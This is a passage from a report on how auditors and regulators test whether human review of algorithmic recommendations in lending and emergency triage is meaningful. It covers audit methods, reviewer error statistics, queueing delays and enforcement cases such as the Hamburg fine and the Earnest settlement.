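The calculation also ignores what applicants lose, and whether errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others. If the model is wrong about 15% of recent immigrants but only 4% of other applicants, reviewing the immigrants' cases would be worth £66 each in the example, even though review might not seem worthwhile at the average error rate. The lender could improve the model or refer thin credit files from every group, since singling out immigrants could itself be discriminatory.

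Finally, the formula treats the model's error rate as fixed, although review may help keep it low. Branch staff who know that an analyst might ring the employer have less reason to overstate an applicant's income, and developers may take more care if someone will notice a strange recommendation. If the lender stops reviewing because only 5% of recommendations are wrong, the rate could rise above 7.1% unnoticed. This deterrent effect is plausible, but its size is unknown. A lender could test for it by removing review in a few randomly chosen branches and having experts check a sample of files from every branch.

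### Delay as a safety cost

In triage, a slower assessment delays the patient being assessed and everyone waiting behind them. Suppose one nurse assesses patients in order of arrival, and an average of ten arrive each hour at random times. If an assessment takes five minutes on average, she can see 12 patients an hour. If considering the AI's suggestion adds half a minute, that falls to 10.9.

The simplest queueing model gives the average wait before assessment as

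(λ/μ) / (μ − λ),

where λ is the number of arrivals per hour and μ is the number of patients the nurse can assess per hour. With five-minute assessments, this is (10/12) / (12 − 10) = 0.417 hours, or 25 minutes.

| | 5-minute assessment | 5.5-minute assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time the nurse is busy | 83% | 92% |
| Average wait | 25 minutes | About 60 minutes |
| Average number waiting | 4 | 10 |
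| Patients who wait more than 15 minutes | 51% | 73% |

The wait more than doubles when each assessment takes 10% longer, because the nurse's spare capacity falls from two patients an hour to 0.9. She then needs much longer to catch up after a cluster of arrivals. At six minutes per assessment she would have no spare capacity, and the queue would keep growing.

The model assumes that arrivals are independent and occur at a constant average rate, that assessment times vary widely, following an exponential distribution, and that nobody leaves. It also gives a long-run average. A queue this close to capacity takes days to settle at an average wait of an hour, but a real rush may last only an afternoon. If every assessment took the same time, the average waits would halve to 12.5 and 30 minutes.

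A real department can also add a second nurse. If both nurses worked from the same queue, the average wait in the slower case would fall to about a minute and a half. Nurses don't always take patients in order, either. Southern Health's *Triage Process Time Audit Criteria* (2024), a Canadian checklist, requires the triage nurse to scan the waiting area for patients who need immediate care each time she enters it. But arrivals bunch at busy times of day, when a single nurse may have no spare capacity even with five-minute assessments.

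Waits before triage can be dangerous because staff don't yet know which patients are seriously ill. NEJM Clinician summarises a study of 3,932 high-acuity patients who came to an American emergency department in 2008 without an ambulance. The median time from arrival to the end of triage was 12.3 minutes, and the longest was 128. More than half of these patients were therefore still waiting for or undergoing triage when a ten-minute target for seeing a doctor passed. For a patient with a tear in the aorta near the heart, the extra 35 minutes in the queueing example would add roughly 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points to the risk of death, based on the hourly estimates given earlier.

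Any added waiting time has to be weighed against better recognition of sick patients. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, nurses with the AI tool gave a high acuity level to 43 more of every 1,000 patients who needed critical care. If all 1,000 had to wait 35 minutes longer, each of those 43 would have to gain almost 14 hours to make up for the total time lost. This is an extreme case, and it doesn't show that the tool slowed those departments down, but a hospital testing an AI tool should time the assessments as well as count the errors.

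Some evidence suggests that shortening triage reduces waiting. *Pivot Nursing* describes a department that introduced a quicker first assessment, based on less information, in late 2012. The average time from arrival to seeing a doctor fell from 71 to 40 minutes, even though more patients came, and the share who left without being seen fell from 2.5% to 1.0%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. Hospitals can also save time after triage. In a 13-week trial at Mayo Clinic Arizona, a protocol for deciding where patients receive care shortened stays by 11 minutes (Medical Economics, 2026).

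A hospital can keep most of the benefit of review without adding half a minute to every assessment. The nurse could enter her own acuity level first, and the tool could interrupt her only when its level differs from hers. If the levels differed for one patient in five, the average assessment would take 5.1 minutes, and the average wait in the example would be 29 minutes instead of 60.

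## How auditors test whether the review is real

A lender can have a thorough policy on human review and well-trained analysts who still miss most of the model's mistakes. Documents, logs and interviews help an auditor judge whether reviewers are in a position to catch mistakes. To find out whether they do catch them, someone has to compare their decisions with a right answer. A thorough audit has eight steps:

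1. Read the policy.
2. Watch reviewers at work.
3. Pull the logs.
4. Compare the caseload with staff hours.
5. Test the override function.
6. Interview reviewers.
7. Have experts re-judge a sample of cases blind.
8. Run seeded cases.

### The Information Commissioner's four controls

The ICO's internal working paper for AI audits, dated March 2022, divides human review into four controls. The ICO's *Human review* covers much of the same material for the public. The table combines the evidence from both.

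| Control | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Reviewers have the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge decisions | Job descriptions, reporting lines, training records, caseloads, and an analysis of how long a meaningful review takes |
| The organisation periodically assesses the outcomes of reviews | A test plan with the sampling method, sample size and acceptable error rate; test results; reports of "mystery shopping" |
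| Reviews do not introduce errors into the AI's future decisions | A log of overrides with reasons, a risk register, and a way to re-review the work of a "rogue" reviewer |
| Another method can take over if reviewers find that the AI is unreliable | A fallback procedure that managers have approved in advance and test periodically |

Mystery shopping is a form of seeded-case testing in which the organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading data that should lead them to disagree with the AI. The ICO's public guidance lists it only as an option and leaves the sample size and acceptable error rate to the organisation, so a bank could set itself an easy test and pass it.

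The working paper's template scores each control from 1 (green) to 4 (red) and averages the scores. An organisation with three green controls and one red, because it had never assessed its reviewers' decisions, would score 1.75. The template labels both 1.5 and 2.2 "reasonable", and 1.75 falls between them. The auditor could still mark the missing assessment as urgent.

According to the ICO's guide to its AI audits, human review is one of 13 areas that an audit may cover, and the ICO agrees the scope with the organisation. The ICO accepts that an inspection of three to five days can't be conclusive. In that time, its auditors can read the results of earlier tests on reviewers, but they would struggle to run large tests of their own, so internal auditors or outside assessors do most of that testing.

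### From the policy to the interviews

The policy should state who may override the AI, on what grounds, and how long a careful review takes. Its date matters too. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes re-evaluating the oversight procedure whenever the system changes. If a bank replaced its model in June but last revised its policy two years earlier, its analysts may be looking for the old model's mistakes. Because the policy shows only what managers intended, the auditor needs other evidence of what reviewers do.

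An auditor can watch an analyst decide files, in person or on a shared screen, to see what the analyst opens and in what order. But people take more care when someone is watching. If the analyst spends 11 minutes on each file during the visit but averaged four in the previous month's logs, the auditor hasn't seen her normal work.

The auditor should take the logs straight from the system, since a manager's summary may leave out awkward cases. A bank that buys its model from a supplier may lack some of the logs needed to reconstruct a decision. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) therefore advises buyers to cover access to evidence in the contract.

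Auditors can use logs to find an analyst who never overrides a recommendation or one who pastes the same reason into every file, but not to determine who was right. Averages can also hide differences between groups of cases. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes hiring managers who considered high-scoring candidates properly but barely looked at low-scoring ones before rejecting them. Lending auditors should therefore check review times for recommended refusals separately.

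Auditors can easily check caseloads against staff hours. Suppose a bank's analysts spent 400 hours last month reviewing 5,200 files, or 4.6 minutes per file. If the bank's own analysis says a meaningful review takes 12 minutes, the analysts can have meaningfully reviewed at most 2,000 of those files. Having enough time per file is weaker evidence that the reviews were meaningful, because the recorded hours can include time when an analyst left a file open and went to lunch.

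The auditor tests the override function by asking an ordinary reviewer to reverse a recommendation on a dummy file in a copy of the system, then following the file through to the letter the applicant would receive. This may reveal that the override needs a manager's password, or that an overnight update restores the original decision. The auditor can test the fallback procedure in the same way. These tests don't show whether reviewers feel free to override recommendations in practice; the Polish client advisers described earlier often did not.

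Interviews can help auditors judge whether the review is real. They can follow *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, in which Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) recommends looking at a reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. An auditor might ask an analyst when she last overrode the model and how her manager reacted. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* offers good tests of competence, such as whether the reviewer can predict how different inputs would change the output and recognise when the output might be wrong.

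In an ICO audit, the organisation draws up the interview schedule in consultation with the auditors. Picking reviewers at random from the log would be safer, because a manager will probably put forward the most confident ones. Auditors also can't learn from interviews about errors the reviewers didn't notice, however frank the reviewers are.

### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose two teams each review 1,000 cases, and the AI's recommendation is wrong in 30 of them. Both teams override 20 recommendations. Team A overrides only wrong ones, while Team B overrides one wrong recommendation and 19 correct ones.

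| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 20 of 30 (67%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Right recommendations spoiled | 0 of 970 | 19 of 970 (2%) |
| Overrides that were right | 100% | 5% |
| Errors before review | 30 | 30 |
| Errors after review | 10 | 48 |

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that reduces the frequency and severity of harm. Team B's review fails that test because it increases the number of errors by 18. The team does little better than chance, since overriding 20 cases at random would correct 0.6 errors on average.

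*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies a measure from signal detection theory to people who check AI work. If *H* is the share of wrong recommendations that a team corrects and *F* is the share of right ones it spoils, the team's sensitivity is

*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes 1.96. A team that can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones scores 0. Because Φ⁻¹ is infinite at 0% and 100%, a standard correction adds half a case to each count and one case to each total. With this correction, Team A scores 3.7 and Team B scores 0.4.

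A team can also catch few errors because it is reluctant to override the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates the ability to tell right advice from wrong advice from the tendency to accept or reject it. Managers should be able to help a team that recognizes wrong advice but hesitates to reject it by encouraging it to override more often. With the same encouragement, Team B would change about 19 correct recommendations to wrong ones for every error it fixed.

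Auditors should also count errors in each direction, because equal performance can hide different error patterns. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) examines this problem. Two triage teams might each leave ten errors uncorrected, but one team's errors could all be over-triage and the other's all under-triage.

The auditor can't fill in the table from the log alone, because the log doesn't record which recommendations were wrong. To identify those, the auditor needs blind re-judging or seeded cases.

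### Re-judging cases blind

In blind re-judging, experts decide a case again without seeing the recommendation or the reviewer's decision. They should otherwise have the information the reviewer had at the time.

The EDPS gives 10% of the logs as an example of a sampling rate. At that rate, a random sample of either team's cases would contain about two overrides, too few to compare the teams reliably. If experts instead re-judged all 20 overrides from each team, they would find 20 good ones from Team A and one from Team B.

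Reviewers miss an error when they agree with a wrong recommendation, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements. Each team agreed with 980 recommendations, of which 10 were wrong for Team A and 29 for Team B. A random sample of a tenth of each team's agreements would contain an average of one error for Team A and about three for Team B. Team A's sample would have about a 35% chance of containing none.

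Even if experts find no errors in a sample of 300 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%). For a bank that makes 50,000 such decisions a year, that could mean about 500 errors.

The experts' own mistakes can distort the results more than the sample size does. If an expert misjudged 5% of cases at random, re-judging all of Team A's agreements would produce about 48 false errors alongside nine or ten real ones. A second expert should therefore check every case in which the first disagrees with the reviewer. Only two or three false errors would remain if the two experts made mistakes independently, but in practice they will tend to get the same hard cases wrong.

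In lending, experts can judge whether a refusal was reasonable on the evidence and followed the lender's policy, but they have no repayment record to check it against. This tests consistency more than accuracy, and experts who share the analyst's prejudices may endorse her worst decisions. A default doesn't prove that approving the loan was a mistake. If an analyst correctly approves 100 loans that each have a 5% risk of default, about five will default.

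In triage, a patient's outcome rarely shows which acuity level was right, so auditors have to compare the nurse's rating with those of a panel of clinicians who first rate each case separately. The auditor should report how often the panel members agreed before they discussed their differences. If they match one another in 80% of cases, it makes little sense to fail a nurse who matches them equally often. The panel should observe patients directly where possible, since the chart may omit what the nurse noticed.

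### Running seeded cases

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a method for testing AI judgment in science that auditors could also use to prepare seeded cases for reviewers. The tester establishes the correct answer independently, keeps a verified version, introduces one known change, and records the time and test conditions.

For a loan case, the auditor could take a fictional application that the bank should approve, add a £9,000 debt belonging to someone with a similar name but a different address, and have the system recommend refusal. A careful analyst can spot the mismatch. With a factual error like this one, the auditor doesn't need to know whether the applicant would have repaid the loan, because the debt doesn't belong on the file either way.

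If reviewers catch 20 of 50 seeded errors, their catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 54%. An increase to 27 of 50 the following year could be due to chance. With 200 seeded errors and the same 40% catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 33% to 47%.

The average catch rate may also hide differences between types of error. Reviewers might catch 18 of 25 mistyped incomes but only 2 of 25 flaws in the model's reasoning. The test should also include correct recommendations, or a reviewer who overrides everything will get a perfect score.

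Adding too many seeded errors can make reviewers unusually alert. If an auditor added 50 seeded errors to Team A's 1,000 cases, the share of wrong recommendations would rise from 3% to 7.6%. Adding those 50 to 10,000 cases with the same underlying error rate would raise the share only to about 3.5%.

Airport security uses a similar system, Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) suggests as a model. The system inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. This helps maintain attention, but the screeners know they will be tested, so their results may overstate how well reviewers perform without such tests.

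Seeded loan cases, in which auditors plant a wrong recommendation, must use only fictional applicants. They also need safeguards that stop the system from contacting a credit bureau, sending a letter or paying out money.

Triage needs stricter separation, because seeded cases must never affect real patients. Even a fictional patient in the live queue would take up a nurse's time and lengthen the wait for others. In the earlier queueing example, one extra five-minute assessment each hour would raise the average wait from 25 minutes to 55. Changing the AI's suggestion for a real patient would be worse, since the nurse might miss the error.

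A hospital should run seeded cases in a training copy of the system, with nurses who are not on duty in the department. It could use actors or recorded patients, and clinicians would have to set the right answers.

Nurses in a simulation know they are being tested, so they may catch more errors than they would on a busy night. *Known Good, Known Bad* recommends comparing a neutral instruction with an explicit request to look for errors. If nurses caught 40% of errors with the neutral instruction and 80% with the explicit request, they would be able to recognise many errors that they don't normally look for.

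### Reviewers who almost never override

A near-zero override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping, although it is commonly said to. DLA Piper points out that an excellent system could produce the same rate, and a review doesn't fail the ICO's earlier test, described by Data Protection Report, just because reviewers routinely agree with the system.

Good reviewers of an accurate model should rarely override it. Suppose 3% of recommendations are wrong, and overriding a correct recommendation does as much harm as accepting a wrong one. The formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* then implies that a reviewer should override only when the evidence is at least 32 times as likely if the recommendation is wrong as if it is right (0.97 / 0.03). If only 0.1% of recommendations are wrong, the evidence must be at least 999 times as likely.

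A high override rate doesn't prove that the review is good. Frequent overrides may come from a poorly calibrated model, inadequate training or a confusing screen. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends examining the reasons for overrides, the time spent on reviews and individual cases alongside the rate. The European Data Protection Supervisor advises organisations not to use a system that needs frequent intervention to work correctly until they have dealt with the risks.

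Seeded cases make a low override rate much easier to interpret. Since the override rate includes every wrong recommendation that the reviewer catches, the share of live recommendations that are wrong should be no higher than about

override rate / catch rate.

Suppose two underwriters each override 10 of 10,000 recommendations, a rate of 0.1%. The first catches 80% of seeded errors, which suggests that no more than about 0.125% of her live recommendations were wrong. She probably agrees so often because the model is usually right. The second catches only 4%, so as many as 2.5% of her live recommendations could have been wrong. These limits are approximate and depend on the seeded errors being about as hard to spot as real ones. If the seeded errors are easier to spot, more of the live recommendations could have been wrong.

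## What audits and enforcement cases have found

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether organisations that require human review pass audits more often, in either lending or triage. The closest figure is from a poll of 950 senior business leaders by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, cited in *When Human Review Becomes Audit Theater* (2026). In that poll, 78% of executives lacked strong confidence that their organisation could pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days. This figure reflects executives' expectations, not audit results, and it doesn't separate organisations with human review from those without it.

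A lender could make the missing comparison by extending the profit test suggested earlier, in which the model alone decides a random half of the referred applications and analysts review the rest. Auditors would check files from both halves against the same criteria without knowing whether the model or an analyst had decided each case. If 80% of the model's files and 85% of the analysts' files met the criteria, the lender would need about 900 files from each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

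Comparing whole organisations would be harder. To detect a difference between audit pass rates of 60% and 75%, researchers would need about 150 organisations with human review and 150 without. They also can't assign banks at random to employ reviewers, so the two groups would differ in other ways. For example, a bank with a large compliance department is more likely to employ reviewers, but would also be more likely to pass audits without them.

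In either version, the audit criteria would have to leave out human review itself. If an audit requires a reviewer, every organisation without one fails, and the comparison shows only that organisations pass more often when they meet one of the audit's requirements.

Without such a study, the nearest evidence comes from enforcement cases and from audits of decisions that people made.

### Fines for unexplained refusals

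In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company. According to the authority's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), algorithms had refused several customers' credit card applications without human involvement, although the customers had good credit. When the customers asked why, the company didn't give them enough information.

The company broke the law by failing to explain its automated decisions. The authority notes that the law allows such automation only under narrow conditions, but it does not accuse the company of breaching them. The law firm Clyde & Co reads the case the same way in *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection* (2025) and points out that automated decisions do not generally breach the disclosure rules.

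An analyst might have prevented the complaints by approving customers with good credit. But if she had signed off on the refusals without knowing why the model made them, the company still could not have explained them. The company responded by improving how it handles customers' requests. That effort and its cooperation lowered the fine considerably. The authority does not mention any new reviewers.

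In a similar earlier case, Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 for failing to explain an automated refusal of a credit card, according to IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision making*.

Human involvement mattered more in Austria, where the data protection authority acted in September 2025 against the credit bureau KSV1870, following complaints initiated by the privacy group noyb. The data protection blog datenschutz-notizen describes a consumer who applied online for an energy contract with the supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. The supplier confirmed the application, then rejected it about a minute later because of KSV1870's score. The authority reconstructed the process and found that no person had taken part in the rejection.

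The authority followed the reasoning of the *SCHUFA* judgment and treated the score itself as an automated decision by KSV1870. None of the legal exceptions applied, because the bureau had no contract with the consumer, the consumer had not consented, and no law authorised the decision. The authority's order, which covers only this consumer's data, prohibits KSV1870 from using that data to calculate scores for automated decisions unless the consumer consents.

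The authority allowed the supplier to automate its check, accepting that this was necessary for the contract, and reprimanded it only for telling the consumer too little. The supplier could have added a human reviewer but didn't need to. The company that faced the prohibition had no control over whether the supplier's staff looked at the application.

The two 2025 cases support a narrower conclusion than the blog's claim that human oversight is essential. A real assessment by the supplier's staff might have kept KSV1870's score from counting as a decision. In Hamburg, however, the company had a duty to give a proper explanation, which it could have done without a reviewer.

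### Staff who overrode the model at Earnest

In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), presents the case as being about the use of AI, but the first allegations in the office's settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, concern employees who overrode the AI. Earnest denies the allegations, and the settlement is not an admission.

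Earnest's model scored applicants and recommended whether to approve them and at what interest rate. Under the company's written policy, a senior credit officer or credit committee had to approve any exception. In practice, according to the attorney general, underwriters could override both the decision and the interest rate until 2018.

The company had no written policy for making these exceptions and no practice of recording them. A five-page appendix listed factors to consider in underwriting but didn't explain how to weigh them. An underwriter could give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, even when the model's score would have meant a higher rate. A single manual adjustment could move an application across the approval threshold, and some applicants with similar finances got different results. In internal messages, staff discussed individual underwriters' biases and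 worried that colleagues were misapplying adjustments.

Other allegations concern parts of the process that ran without a reviewer. Until September 2017, the refinancing model used the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college, which the attorney general says penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until June 2023, the system automatically refused anyone who had neither citizenship nor a green card, before considering whether they could repay. A reviewer would have helped these applicants only if the company had let reviewers override the rule.

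The attorney general also alleges that Earnest designed a later model, at least in part, to replicate its earlier lending decisions. If so, the underwriters' inconsistent judgments could have continued to affect applicants after the company removed the underwriters' discretion. Earnest had not tested its models for unequal effects on different groups or its underwriters' decisions for fair-lending problems.

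The settlement neither bans overrides nor requires human review. If Earnest uses human judgment in underwriting, it must:

- train its underwriters in fair-lending law;
- check their decisions every year;
- put controls on overrides of scores and prices;
- document each judgmental decision and keep the record for at least four years.

The company must also test its models annually, stop using the college default rate and school rank, and confirm that the reasons it gives refused applicants are accurate. The settlement doesn't divide the $2.5 million among the allegations, so the share for the overrides is unknown.

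### Loan officers' discounts

In 2021, examiners from the CFPB, the US federal consumer finance regulator, found that mortgage lenders had discriminated against African American and female borrowers in granting pricing exceptions, which are departures from the lender's standard price. The lenders had too little control over how their loan officers used their discretion to grant these exceptions.

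NAFCU's *Fall 2021 CFPB Supervisory Highlights Part I*, a summary by a credit union trade group, adds that the examiners found no evidence to explain the gaps. Loan officers had sometimes given white men a discount to match a competitor's offer, with no record that the customer had asked for one. The summary also notes that US regulators' shared examination procedures treat discretion as a possible sign of unequal treatment in pricing.

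These findings concern exceptions to standard prices, not reviews of AI recommendations. They are still relevant because an officer who lowers a standard price is doing much the same thing as one who overrides a recommended rate. Suppose that 10% of 2,000 white male borrowers get an exception, but only 7% of 2,000 Black borrowers do. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The lender can defend it only if it has kept a copy of the rival offer behind each exception, so that it can check whether one group brought in more offers.

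| Case | What the authority objected to | Part human review played |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg, €492,000 fine | Poor explanations of automated refusals | There was none, but its absence was not the stated breach |
| Berlin, €300,000 fine | No proper explanation of an automated refusal | The bank automated the decision; the fine was for the lack of explanation |
| KSV1870, prohibition | A score that led directly to rejection | Nobody at the energy supplier reviewed the rejection |
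| Earnest, $2.5 million settlement | Uncontrolled overrides, discriminatory inputs and rules, inaccurate reasons | Overrides were part of the alleged violation |
| US mortgage lenders, examination findings | Discriminatory pricing exceptions | Staff discretion caused the violation, with no AI reported |

### Why the cases can't give a pass rate

Calculating a pass rate requires knowing how many organisations the authorities checked and how many passed, but enforcement cases cover only the failures that someone discovered. The Hamburg and Berlin authorities didn't name the companies they fined, so outsiders can't look up how those companies handle their other decisions.

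Human review may also affect which breaches regulators find, because applicants whom a computer refuses within a minute may be more likely to complain. For example, if 800 lenders had reviewers and 200 did not, and 10% of each group broke the law, there would be 80 offenders with reviewers and 20 without. If the regulator caught 5% of the offenders with reviewers and 30% of those without, it would fine four of the 800 lenders with reviewers (0.5%) and six of the 200 without (3%). Lenders without reviewers would then seem six times as likely to break the law, although the true rates were equal.

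The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Investigators read messages in which Earnest's underwriters discussed their doubts, and a model working alone would have left no such messages.

### How often nurses get urgency wrong

Audits of triage accuracy count correct decisions as well as errors. Sibilio and colleagues give a range of 14.5% to 33% for mis-triage, which combines under-triage and over-triage. They cite a study from South Korea, one from Brazil (Hinson, Martinez and colleagues, 2018, *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*) and a much larger one from the United States.

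*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) covers 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments between 2016 and 2020. Nurses assigned the acuity levels without AI recommendations. The researchers judged whether each level was right by looking at the care the patient later received. They counted a level 3 patient as under-triaged if the patient later needed one of the more critical treatments on their list, and a level 2 or 3 patient as over-triaged if the patient needed fewer than two kinds of resource.

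Sax and colleagues also counted what they call meaningful errors. For under-triage, these mainly involve patients in levels 3 and 4 who needed critical treatment, and for over-triage, patients in levels 2 and 3 who needed no resources. The second row below shows their counts converted to shares of all visits.

| Errors counted | Under-triage | Over-triage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.3% | 28.9% | 32.2% |
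| Meaningful only | 1.1% | 7.0% | 8.1% |

For the same nurses and patients, the error rate was therefore either a third or a twelfth, depending on the definition of error. Under the broader definition, some correct decisions also count as errors. For example, a nurse rightly assigns level 2 to a man with a sudden, severe headache, because he could be bleeding into his brain. If he goes home after one normal scan, the nurse's decision counts as an error because he used only one resource.

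The low rate of under-triage can make triage look safer than it is. Nurses identified only 66% of critically ill patients, but few patients are critically ill, so missing a third of them adds little to the overall rate. A hospital with these results would have met a target of no more than 5% under-triage.

Under-triage rates also varied threefold across the 21 departments. The study's counts imply that nurses under-triaged 4.0% of Black patients and 3.1% of white patients, and over-triaged 34.6% of Black patients and 26.0% of white patients. These figures aren't adjusted for differences in age, illness or hospital.

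Some of the errors came from missing information. About half of the 24,181 under-triaged level 3 patients who received a drug from the second most critical group were given concentrated glucose, which treats dangerously low blood sugar. More than half of the patients given glucose were taking insulin or a similar diabetes drug. A finger-prick test at triage might have identified many of them. A nurse reviewing an AI's suggestion would probably have missed them too if neither the nurse nor the AI had a blood sugar reading.

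*The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* reports an even higher rate. Among 145 patients with chest pain or shortness of breath, mis-triage was 66.8% with the Emergency Severity Index and 29.6% with a scale designed for such patients. The study judged urgency by whether patients ended up in a critical care unit, and nearly half went home. By that standard, sending a patient with chest pain straight to a doctor counts as over-triage if the patient's heart turns out to be fine.

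At most, these rates measure how well nurses judge urgency by themselves. A nurse who reviews an AI's suggestion may do better or worse, so none of these rates is a failure rate for human review.

### Call audits and the pass mark

Telephone triage provides evidence closer to what is missing, because the staff work with software and routine audits have a pass mark. In England, people who ring the NHS 111 health line first speak to a call handler, who uses software called NHS Pathways. It supplies the questions and recommends what should happen next, following fixed rules rather than learning from data. A clinician often takes over after that. According to NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026), clinicians assessed 7.8 million calls that year, or 45% of those triaged.

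South East Coast Ambulance Service (SECAmb) uses the same software for emergency calls. Its auditors listen to a sample of calls and score each out of 100%. A call that scores below 86% fails, under SECAmb's *Telephone Triage Audit and Practice Development* (2025). The pass rates in the table are shares of audited calls and come from SECAmb's *EOC Practice Development Team Annual Report 2023/24* (2024).

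| Type of call | Who handled it | Audits | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Call handlers | 58 | 83% |
| Falls | Call handlers | 50 | 80% |
| Road traffic collisions | Call handlers | 68 | 59% |
| Cardiac arrest | Call handlers | 74 | 51% |
| Falls | Clinicians | 75 | 84% |
| Back pain | Clinicians | 18 | 78% |
| Second checks on ambulance decisions | Clinicians | 26 | 54% |

The audits mainly test whether staff used the software properly and followed procedure. The criteria come from the software's licence, its training guidance and the service's own policies. A clinician who never opens the software fails a live audit, even if their advice is good. One criterion is whether the call reached a safe and appropriate outcome, but the auditor judges only the decision at the end of the call, not what happened to the patient afterwards.

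In SECAmb's cardiac arrest calls, the pass rate for following procedure was almost unrelated to how soon call handlers began giving instructions for chest compressions. In November 2023, the pass rate was the highest of the year at 58%, and the average delay before instructions began was 3 minutes 51 seconds. In December, the pass rate fell to the year's lowest, 41%, but the delay also fell, to 3 minutes 14 seconds. A manager who looked only at the pass rate would have thought December the worst month for these patients. Over the 11 months with figures, the correlation between pass rate and delay was about 0.09, though this is a short series, and a quick start doesn't guarantee survival.

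*Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, a Dutch study of out-of-hours centres, found that even when staff gave the right self-care advice, they had asked so few of the required questions that the advice was little more than an educated guess. An audit of outcomes alone would pass such a call. Audits of procedure are useful because they can catch the inadequate questioning, which might lead to wrong advice for the next caller.

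Some errors come from faults in the procedure rather than from the staff following it. *The implementation of the nationwide out-of-hours phone number 1733 in Belgium* audited 164 calls that operators had assigned to a catch-all protocol for people who feel unwell for no clear reason. That protocol was the correct choice in only 27% of the calls. In 31%, the operator had missed a keyword pointing to another protocol, and in a further 23%, the right protocol didn't exist.

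Judging calls by patient outcomes also has problems. *Identifying performance indicators to measure overall performance of telephone triage* says the critical measure is whether patients received the help they needed, but found that earlier studies had rarely assessed such outcomes separately. Outcomes also depend on whether patients follow the advice. In one study it cites, only 66.5% of those advised to go to an emergency department did so, and it would be hard to blame the call handler when patients didn't go.

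SECAmb's pass rates are also less exact than they look. When auditors meet to compare their marking, differences of 6 to 10 points are acceptable as long as they all agree on whether the call passes. Near the pass mark, a difference of that size determines whether a call passes. Staff can appeal against a fail but not a pass, so appeals correct harsh marking more often than lenient marking. Experienced staff normally have three audits a month, and someone with an 80% chance of passing each audit has only a 51% chance of passing all three.

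### Clinicians who check the software's decision

The last row of the table comes closest to an audit of human review. When the software recommended an ambulance for a less urgent emergency, a clinician rang the patient and could change the decision. Clinicians overrode 101 of 196 decisions (52%). Only 14 of the 26 audited calls passed. The auditors would have reached a different outcome from the clinicians in 27% of calls, mostly because the clinicians hadn't asked enough questions.

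SECAmb doesn't report how often the original decision was right, so these figures can't show whether the checks helped, but they allow a rough worst-case estimate. The published percentages are consistent only if the 27% refers to all 196 calls, which would mean about 53 disagreements. In the worst case, all of these would be among the 101 decisions that clinicians changed, and the original decision would have been right each time. The clinicians would then have corrected about 48 decisions and replaced about 53 correct ones with wrong ones.

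If the disagreements were spread evenly across changed and unchanged decisions, only about 27 would be among the changes. The clinicians would then have corrected about 74 decisions and made at most 27 worse. So the review probably improved the decisions even though nearly half of its audits failed. This estimate relies on auditors from the same ambulance service, who might be inclined to agree with their colleagues.

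Human review can also lower an organisation's audit results by giving it another standard to meet. The target is for 90% of people who need an urgent call from an NHS 111 clinician to get one within 20 minutes. The Care Quality Commission (CQC) reports that 40% did in 2024/25, up from 31% the year before, and that no provider met the target. A service that relied on the software alone would not be measured on callbacks, but that wouldn't make it safer.

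### Managers who followed the scores

The most direct official study of whether people are really involved in decisions comes from another field, recruitment. The ICO examined how British employers use software that scores job applicants. Most employers believed the software only supported their decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose whom to take forward. The evidence indicated that many of the decisions were fully automated in practice.

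Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applicants. In the earlier example, the manager barely looked at low-scoring candidates despite being trained to review every score. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, so a manager using the same software can provide human review for some candidates and not others.

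The ICO doesn't say how many employers fell short, so this review can't give a pass rate. Lenders and hospitals may also behave differently from employers. An employer with 300 applicants for one job loses little by ignoring the bottom 200, but a lender loses money on each good borrower it turns away. A triage nurse has to assess everyone who arrives, including patients with low scores. The closest parallel to an employer ignoring low-ranked applicants is a loan officer with a long queue who reads the likely approvals carefully and clicks through the likely refusals.

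### Complete files and wrong decisions

Auditors can check records faster than they can check decisions, and many of their criteria concern records. Even the ICO's controls on the accuracy of reviews, described earlier, mostly require documents.

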